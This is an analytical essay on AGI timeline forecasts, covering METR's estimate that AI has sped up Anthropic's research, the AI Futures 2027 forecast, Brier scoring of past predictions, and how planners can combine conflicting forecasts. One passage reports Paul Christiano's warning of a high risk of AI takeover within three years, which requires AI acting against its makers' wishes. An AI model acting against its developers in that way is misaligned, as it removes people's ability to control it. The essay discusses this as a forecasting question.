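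These figures conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's "factor of 2" in August referred to the effect of AI alone, while METR's doubling includes every cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. Anthropic's statement was defensible, though readers of the public version would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

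### From METR's estimate to 2027

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition carries real weight, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September. The authors also take METR's report to imply a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone, and they used several methods to turn this and other recent data into a date:

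| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

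The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on one company's data about one year. If recent progress was slower than Anthropic's index indicates, or if the company's staff exaggerate their uplift, several of these dates would shift together.

The February date has another problem. Three months earlier, the model had given less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. To get the new date, the forecasters kept only the runs in which this happened. That is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right and had the wrong inputs. But such an unlikely result under the model is also evidence that its structure is wrong, in which case the runs they kept are no more reliable than the rest. The forecasters acknowledge this. They looked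 for the cause, reached no firm conclusion, and also relied on the simpler extrapolations. When they also required the runs to match a smaller AI speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders challenge influential models of this kind as thoroughly as they challenge climate and economic models, and compare the models' predictions with events. AI Futures deserves credit for publishing the comparison within days, but it is still checking its own work.

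The forecast also assumes that METR's central estimate is right. At the low end of METR's range, progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone makes progress about 1.24 times as fast. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15x and 1.3x this year. The low-end result falls within that range, so the August forecasts would need little revision.

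### What the critics dispute

Naam compared benchmarks with real research tasks and found that AI reliably finishes only short ones. He thinks the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of tasks AI could reliably finish by more than a hundredfold. He also argues that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. His evidence is a serious problem for the time-horizon method, but less of one for METR's finding, because AI can speed up research without finishing long tasks alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assistance and much less from AI working independently. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to work independently, so Naam's data count against expecting one within a year.

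Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later grew less comfortable with it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that computing power for experiments, not training, is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR has ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause. If Anthropic's researchers got better results because they could run many more experiments, AI's share of the speed-up could be well below 80%.

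His other objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats this as another research problem, which superhuman AI researchers would solve quickly. People who expect AGI later often think this step depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data on kinds of work that leave few records. METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research, not how long this step would take, so a forecaster could accept all its findings and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

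thezvi takes a rough middle position. He considers AI progress very dangerous and thinks the latest forecasts moved in the right direction. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but if nobody slows development, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also warns against plans that work only if the decisive events happen in 2027.

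The next year or two should give some evidence about Tadepalli's second objection. If AI takes over most AI research and then improves just as fast at law, management and other work with few clear measures of success, the model's treatment of the last step will look sound. If research speeds up several times over but progress in those fields stays slow, forecasts of AGI will need a separate estimate for each kind of work.

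## Checking past forecasts against what happened

A forecaster with a good record deserves more trust, so it would help to know which of these methods has worked before. Nobody can say which has worked for AGI itself, but people have also made many smaller predictions about AI, and many of those can now be checked against what happened.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the first thing to check. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, detects this. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

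Suppose five out of ten possible events happen. Dana gives each of them 50% and scores 0.25, where lower is better. Erik gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. His squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 on eight questions and 0.8² = 0.64 on two, for an average of 0.16. Fay has the same hunches as Erik but rounds them to 100% and 0%. Her squared error is 0 on eight questions and 1 on the other two, so she scores 0.20. Dana and Erik are both perfectly calibrated, but Erik scores better because he can also tell likely events from unlikely ones. Fay can tell them apart as well as Erik does, but her overconfidence makes her score worse than his.

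AGI will arrive once or never, so we can't average a forecaster's scores over many arrivals. If it doesn't arrive by the end of 2026, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance by then gets a Brier score of 0.04, and one who gave it 2% gets 0.0004. Both scores are good, and we can learn almost nothing from the difference about which forecaster is right about 2035. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's weaknesses, saying that it "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration".

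The few AGI dates that have already passed are also a biased sample, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. Nobody can show that a forecast of 2060 is too late until some system qualifies as AGI, which would prove all the later dates wrong at once. Every date that has passed was too early, at least under demanding definitions of AGI, but that doesn't show that the remaining dates are too early as well.

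### The predictions of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, almost thirty years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

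People repeat these predictions because they failed so badly, so the predictions may not be typical of their time. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at a wider collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One possible explanation is that a date twenty years away is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough for the forecaster to have retired by then. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

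Ninety-five predictions over six decades is fewer than two a year, and people who think AGI is centuries away seldom publish a date. Katja Grace also found in 2016 that a spreadsheet error had produced another of the paper's conclusions, that experts and laypeople gave similar dates.

The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the idea that AGI is always twenty years away. Researchers put HLMI 45 years ahead in 2016 and about 17 years ahead in December 2024, so the expected wait fell by about 28 years in roughly eight years. However, the latest figure falls inside Armstrong and Sotala's window, which is a reason for some suspicion.

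### What forecasters expected for 2025 and 2026

The 2016 survey of researchers also asked for forecasts of particular milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares twelve of these forecasts with what happened and finds that six were too early and six too late. The researchers were badly wrong only about the video game *Angry Birds*, where they had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people.

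More recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest, most of them recruited through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were unusually bullish. Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 relies partly on forecasts from LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Some of the results were:

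| Measure and target date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest survey) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest survey) | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest survey) | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |
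| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

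Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than those of most LEAP panelists, so the typical panelist did worse than the table suggests. The time-horizon forecasts have done better so far. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and METR added the new model on 8 May, before the survey closed. The new figure passed only the public's forecast, but the other two will also be too low unless growth almost stops for the rest of the year.

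As the two FrontierMath rows show, the AI Digest respondents, forecasting around the start of 2025, were almost exactly right about the end of that year. Oddly, Todd gave a lower figure in August, though he had more information and was forecasting for a date a year later. He explains that he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how scores grow, since on a steady exponential a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%.

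Even optimistic respondents underestimated revenue growth. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, when it actually grew by a factor of 4.8, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

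Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress even more than AI researchers did. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, expecting within six months what typically took six to 18 months. This ranking may not last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 tournament in which the most and least accurate groups of participants were statistically indistinguishable. Experts and superforecasters were both much more accurate than educated members of the public, but as individuals they were less accurate than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Such rules work well for rare events and slow-moving quantities, which were the subject of many of the questions.

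Todd also belongs to the group he is scoring. He joined LEAP in August 2025, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He is candid about his errors, but having forecast progress that was too slow is an easy error to admit for someone with that view. This doesn't change the numbers in the table, though another reviewer might have picked different ones.

Forecasts that progress would level off have also done badly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team at the Wharton business school that fitted several curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown. The next model released had a time horizon well above their curve.

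### Mathematics

The biggest apparent miss is in unsolved mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. That date was strange even then, because the same survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven questions, the Millennium problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the start of 2026. That September OpenAI announced an AI solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

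Neither is settled. In late October Todd wrote that nobody had formally validated the Navier–Stokes result and that doing so could take several years. VentureBeat described the Riemann proof as machine-verified, which means that a program has checked that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the statement in the program is the Riemann hypothesis. How much of the credit belongs to AI is also arguable, since people supplied the initial strategies. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication for mathematicians to accept a proof, so it can't award either prize before late 2028.

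Even if both proofs fail, 2054 looks much too late, since OpenAI claimed in October to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a Millennium-type solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If one of the proofs holds up, his Brier score on that question will be 0.93² = 0.86, close to the worst possible. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such a result. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

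### Predictions that were too early

Company leaders and prominent researchers have also missed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and graded four of them as misses:

- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025;
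- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Geoffrey Hinton's, in 2016, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.

Of these forecasts, Musk's comes closest to predicting a date for AGI. Whether Amodei's was right depends heavily on whose code one counts. Hinton's combined a claim about what AI could do with a claim about the demand for radiologists. The second claim was clearly wrong, since the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. The AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton on employment alone, so its grade doesn't show how well AI reads scans.

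The one success was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the site credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano, giving it at least a 16% chance to Christiano's 8%. At those figures their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better but still poor. This is a good reason to ask for probabilities instead of verdicts of "hit" and "miss".

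One success in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict on company leaders, but five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to include the most reckless. Todd's phrase "only a little" is also generous, since taking 18 months instead of six is a threefold delay. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The end of 2027 was then about three years away, so a threefold delay would move the date to late 2033. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to longer forecasts.

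Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, so another prominent forecast will soon reach its date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the forecast in terms specific enough to check and gives that version about a 6% chance of coming true.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Daniel Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before he led the writing of *AI 2027*. His 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* forecast the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose writer also worked on the scenario, judges that he got most of it right up to early 2025. AI first beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* and the United States limited chip exports to China in late 2022, both well before he had predicted. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that never came.

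Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measure how fast events have moved compared with the newer scenario. In February they put the overall pace on numerical predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's, which means the world takes about 18 months to cover what the scenario covers in 12. By July, preliminary analysis of newer data suggested 75%, and in October Todd gave a range of 70–90%.

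The overall figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Time horizons grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve one uses, because the group's first published graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the overall figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, which they consider a worse guide.

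AI's contribution to research speed is behind schedule mainly because the authors have since lowered their estimate of its starting level. In a later comment, the AI Futures Project calls this grade "arguably" too harsh. Forecasters who grade themselves tend to be lenient, but 65% is not a flattering score, and the authors published the individual results so that others could check them.

In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, counting from its publication in April 2025, that progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would end in about November 2028 at 75% of the pace and in spring 2028 at 90%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

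All of these dates assume that the scenario's later chapters will come true at the same pace as its opening did. The predictions graded in February concern 2025, when the scenario's AI is only beginning to help with research. A forecaster could get that year nearly right by extending trends and still be wrong about the scenario's best-known claim, that automated research leads to superintelligence within a year.

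Outsiders who use other measures grade the scenario very differently. Todd notes that it underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the scenario looks far too fast given the hundredfold gap Naam found on real research tasks.

### An annual scorecard and "AGI 2027"

Since 2018, the State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, and each edition grades the previous set. According to State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The latest ten did worse, with two hits, five partials and three misses. Many of the misses were wrong only in being too early, such as the 2023 prediction that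 someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year.

The 48% hit rate is hard to judge because the predictions come without probabilities. It would be superb if each event had a 10% chance of happening and poor if each had an 80% chance. The grading can also be lenient. The prediction that more than $100 million would be invested in "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" counts as a hit only if the total includes money raised by Anthropic, which spends much of its money on building and selling AI.

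State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine new predictions, the last of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It has no definition, test or judge, so it fails the report's own standard that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes the same complaint, but allows that the line may be more a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious measurement. Another of the nine would be more informative about AGI. It predicts that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power.

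### Whether AGI dates should move

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, their AGI dates might be too late as well. The AI Digest survey directly tests part of this argument. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that they were no more accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters, so they needn't change their dates when AI reaches a benchmark score sooner than expected.

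The history of chess supports her argument. The chess champion that Simon and Newell predicted did arrive, but it could only play chess. Today's models are far more general, but FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open mathematics problems all involve the same kind of task, a clear question with an answer that others can check. Faster progress than expected on all of them is therefore closer to one surprise than to three. If benchmark scores are also improving faster than performance on real work, as Naam argues, forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still overestimate progress on real work.

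Revenue is better evidence for earlier AGI dates, because customers were paying for something they found useful. AI also helped with more work tasks than expected, 5.7% at the end of 2025 compared with the 4% most LEAP panelists had forecast. But a company can earn a lot from an AI assistant that helps workers without replacing them.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd, they have been right so far. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says the prediction that AI would improve quickly has held up, but the prediction that it would transform the world hasn't yet. Economic effects could, however, lag AGI by years. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus grades himself right on sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025, including that agents would be unreliable.

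The recent record therefore justifies forecasting faster progress on benchmarks over the next year. Forecast dates for AGI should change less, and by an amount that depends on the reasons behind them. A researcher who expected HLMI in 2042 partly because hard mathematics seemed decades away now has good reason to choose an earlier date, but FrontierMath results give almost no reason to change a date chosen because robots are clumsy.

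## Turning conflicting forecasts into usable probabilities

People who set budgets or draft laws need probabilities for particular years, but AGI forecasters don't agree on them. Planners can derive their own probabilities from the separate forecasts, but only after working out what each forecaster is predicting and why they disagree.

### The case for arrival before 2030

Most people who expect AGI this decade argue that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it is getting better at helping to build its successors. The essay calls for a slowdown and doesn't give a year for AGI. In May, NDTV reported that he didn't expect to wait much beyond 2027 for AI that is better than people at almost everything. His own term is "powerful AI", which he defined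 in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

Lifland and colleagues at AI Futures expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, largely because of METR's review of Anthropic. They calculate that, if the review is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence follows in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

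Paul Christiano's recent change of mind is the most striking. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and until this year was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself. In 2023 he gave figures of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and Patel called these "relatively modest timelines" in *Preventing an AI takeover*. In his November 2026 lectures, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

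That is a forecast of people losing control, and it can't be converted into a date for AGI. A takeover requires AI that is both capable and acting against its makers' wishes, and it might not require every skill that AGI includes. Christiano forecast capability in a podcast he recorded the same month. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of AI much better than people at almost everything within a year. Patel, the host, summarised this as a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down.

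Christiano argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. He thinks AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the field had seen in the previous decade, and he asks what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power than mathematics, but also gets much more money and attention. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

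### The case for 2030 to 2035

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, was the best-known person in this range until this year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, or between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. In May he said around 2030. By October, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it within two to three years, which puts him among the people who expect AGI before 2030. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, but they agree that his forecast has moved earlier. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take the subject seriously.

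Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In April he listed what is still missing as continuous learning from experience, better memory, and reasoning that doesn't fail on simple steps. This list is still a good argument for AGI arriving in the early 2030s. If one or two of these abilities need a new idea that takes a few years to find and build into products, AGI arrives after 2030 even if progress never stops.

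Two rough calculations give similar dates. Todd found that progress can take up to three times as long as company leaders expect. If AGI takes three times as long as Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, it would arrive between late 2032 and late 2035. METR's time horizons would also reach the stricter target in late 2032 if they keep doubling every four months.

The Metaculus median of November 2030 also falls in this range, but it is weaker support than it seems. If half of a crowd expects AGI around 2028 and the other half expects it after 2040, the median can fall in the early 2030s even though hardly anyone expects AGI then. The spread of the Metaculus forecast suggests some disagreement of this kind, since only half of the probability lies between early 2028 and late 2036.

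### The case for later, or for another route

Yann LeCun disputes how human-level AI will be built more than when it will arrive. He argues that a model trained mainly to predict text learns too little about the physical world to plan in it. He thinks human-level AI needs systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data and can predict the results of their own actions. In October 2024 he estimated that human-level AI was several years to a decade away, which is sooner than many people who quote him would guess. He avoids the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialised too.

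Gary Marcus thinks language models fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data, and that AGI will have to combine these models with explicit rules and symbols, as in ordinary computer programs. He has mostly bet against other people's early dates instead of naming one of his own. This year's mathematical results don't clearly count against his view, because a language model working with a program that checks proofs is close to the combination he recommends.

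Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. His main argument was about reliability. A system that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration, but in his experience going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. Two months later he tried the new coding agents. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* quotes him comparing them to a "powerful alien tool" and describing a magnitude 9 earthquake in his profession. He didn't give a new date with that remark, so his forecast of a decade predates his surprise at these agents.

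The median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gives AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and 40% by 2050, allowing for the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century. A panel's median doesn't include an argument, but LEAP's definition makes a late date easier to defend because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the slowest one.

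### Whether present methods are enough

A forecaster can think AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon, though many people treat needing a breakthrough and being far away as the same claim. Hassabis expects AGI by 2029 but still lists missing abilities, and some researchers in the Cybernews poll also combined an early date with the need for a breakthrough.

Recent progress supports forecasters who expect the breakthroughs to continue. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. Reasoning models produced most of this improvement, largely without bigger training runs, which the article takes as a sign that more such techniques remain to be found. LeCun could be right that the language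 models of 2022 would never have become AGI, but AGI could still arrive early because companies have since adopted new methods.

The best evidence against AGI arriving soon is that AI's abilities are uneven. GPT-5, for example, lacks long-term memory. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told NDTV that reproducing some human behaviour would take entirely different kinds of model, and that original training data is running short.

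The optimists' forecasts would be clearly supported if a system started an unfamiliar office job, learned it over several months as a new employee would, and remembered what it had learned without its developer retraining it. If budgets rise rapidly for two more years and no such system appears, people like Amodei should move their forecasts later.

Hassabis has proposed a more demanding test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it worked out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that AI can originate ideas, if nothing written later had leaked into the training data. Failure would be weak evidence that it can't, since almost no human physicist could have done it either, and too little text may survive from before 1911 to train a good model.

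### Whether AI research speeds itself up enough

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled is the main evidence that AI research is accelerating, and it has changed many forecasters' views. Published AI researchers used to think an automated AI researcher was very far away. 80,000 Hours notes that in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033. AI Futures now expects AI more capable than that in 2027. Published AI researchers have a poor record on related questions. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

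Christiano's analogy with mathematics partly supports early dates. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, so an AI can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. To check an idea for training models, researchers often have to run an experiment on many expensive chips, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The mathematical results show that AI can find good ideas when testing them takes little computation, but they are much weaker evidence that it can choose which expensive experiment to run.

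The contest that the State of AI Report predicts for 2027, between an autonomous AI team and human-led researchers, would help test these forecasts. If the AI team won, people who expect AGI after 2040 should move their dates much earlier. Sarma and colleagues suggest that long timelines would also need revising if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. The AI Futures forecast, on the other hand, will be wrong in its central claim if Anthropic's pace falls back towards its old rate during 2027, or if the leading companies still depend on human researchers to choose research directions at the end of that year.

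### Whether skill on tests carries over to messy work

Naam's comparison of benchmarks with research tasks inside Google and OpenAI is the best evidence that AI is less capable than its test scores suggest. Bengio and colleagues give one likely reason: developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released the kind of detail that OpenAI has. METR's finding of a doubled pace concerns only Anthropic. So the best evidence for early dates and the best evidence against them come from different companies, and both could be accurate. If Anthropic published its models' success rates on its own research tasks, broken down by task length, that would probably do more to settle the argument than another benchmark.

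If AI systems achieve high success rates on tasks that take an expert several days, in ordinary workplaces and without anyone clarifying the instructions for them, Naam and Marcus should expect AGI sooner. If those rates stay low through 2028 while benchmark scores keep rising, forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks should predict later dates.

### "AI as normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mainly about how long an AI capability takes to change how people live and work, though the two are often counted among those who expect AGI late. They distinguish between new AI methods, useful products built with them, and adoption, and they argue that adoption is slow for reasons that better models don't remove. Organisations have to rearrange their work, as factories did for electricity, and regulators and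 professionals want evidence before AI is used where mistakes can kill.

One example is a tool the software company Epic made to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Hospitals that have had a tool fail this way will be careful with the next one, however good it is.

None of this rules out AGI in 2028. A laboratory could build a system that does every office task while hospitals, courts and schools take until the 2040s to reorganise around it. In a companion essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because crossing a particular capability level would not produce sudden effects. "AI as normal technology" therefore belongs in a planner's estimate of how long effects take to follow AGI, not in an average as a low probability of AGI by 2030.

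There are two complications. The first is that the essay also makes some predictions about capability, such as that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events like elections. That prediction still held in May 2026, when AI systems were well behind Metaculus's professional forecasters. The second is that much less slows adoption inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research on the day it is ready. So slow adoption by hospitals is a good reason to doubt that most people's jobs would change in 2028, but not to doubt the AI Futures forecast for 2027.

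### Converting the forecasts to one definition

A planner who wants to combine forecasts should start by choosing one event. In what follows it is the existence, in any laboratory, of an AI system that does virtually all non-physical work at least as well as top human experts. The latest forecasts need different corrections before they fit that definition:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Correction needed |
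|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Lower, to allow for a slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Higher, for a harder event; lower, for a slowdown |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full human cognitive range | 2028 or 2029 | He gives no probability, so the planner must guess one |
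| Metaculus, October 2026 | Four tests, including building a model car | 50% by November 2030 | Earlier without the robot; later because it has no long projects |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039 | Earlier, since agreement may lag behind the capability |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About a decade | No probability, and over a year old |

When a forecast is for a step on the way to the chosen event, the planner must also estimate the chance that the event follows. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and the planner thinks there is a 60% chance that AI able to do all office work would follow within two years. The chance of the chosen event by the end of 2030 is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Most of the disagreement between AI Futures and critics such as Tadepalli is about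 the second estimate.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) puts forecasts from 15 sources, including Amodei, Hassabis and Metaculus, on a single chart. It converts them to a common definition, under which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledges that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them, obviously including Metaculus, whose question requires a robot. A rough conversion like this is still better than comparing the raw dates, as long as the planner records each guess so others can change it.

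Planners should base each probability on the forecaster's original wording. The largely machine-drafted RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is a useful guide to the field, but it gets at least one forecast wrong. It says that the AI Impacts estimate for the full automation of labour requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey asked only when machines could carry out every occupation, not when they would be put to use. Planners who relied on RAND's wording would attribute the 69-year gap between the survey's two dates to slow adoption, and would wrongly discard 2116 as a forecast of deployment rather than capability.

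### Counting copied forecasts once

Ten forecasts based on the same evidence are worth much less than ten independent ones. If n forecasters are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, then averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If we guess that the correlation among 15 forecasters is 0.6, the effective number is 15 / 9.4, or about 1.6. Adding a hundred more forecasters of the same kind would barely raise it, because it can't exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

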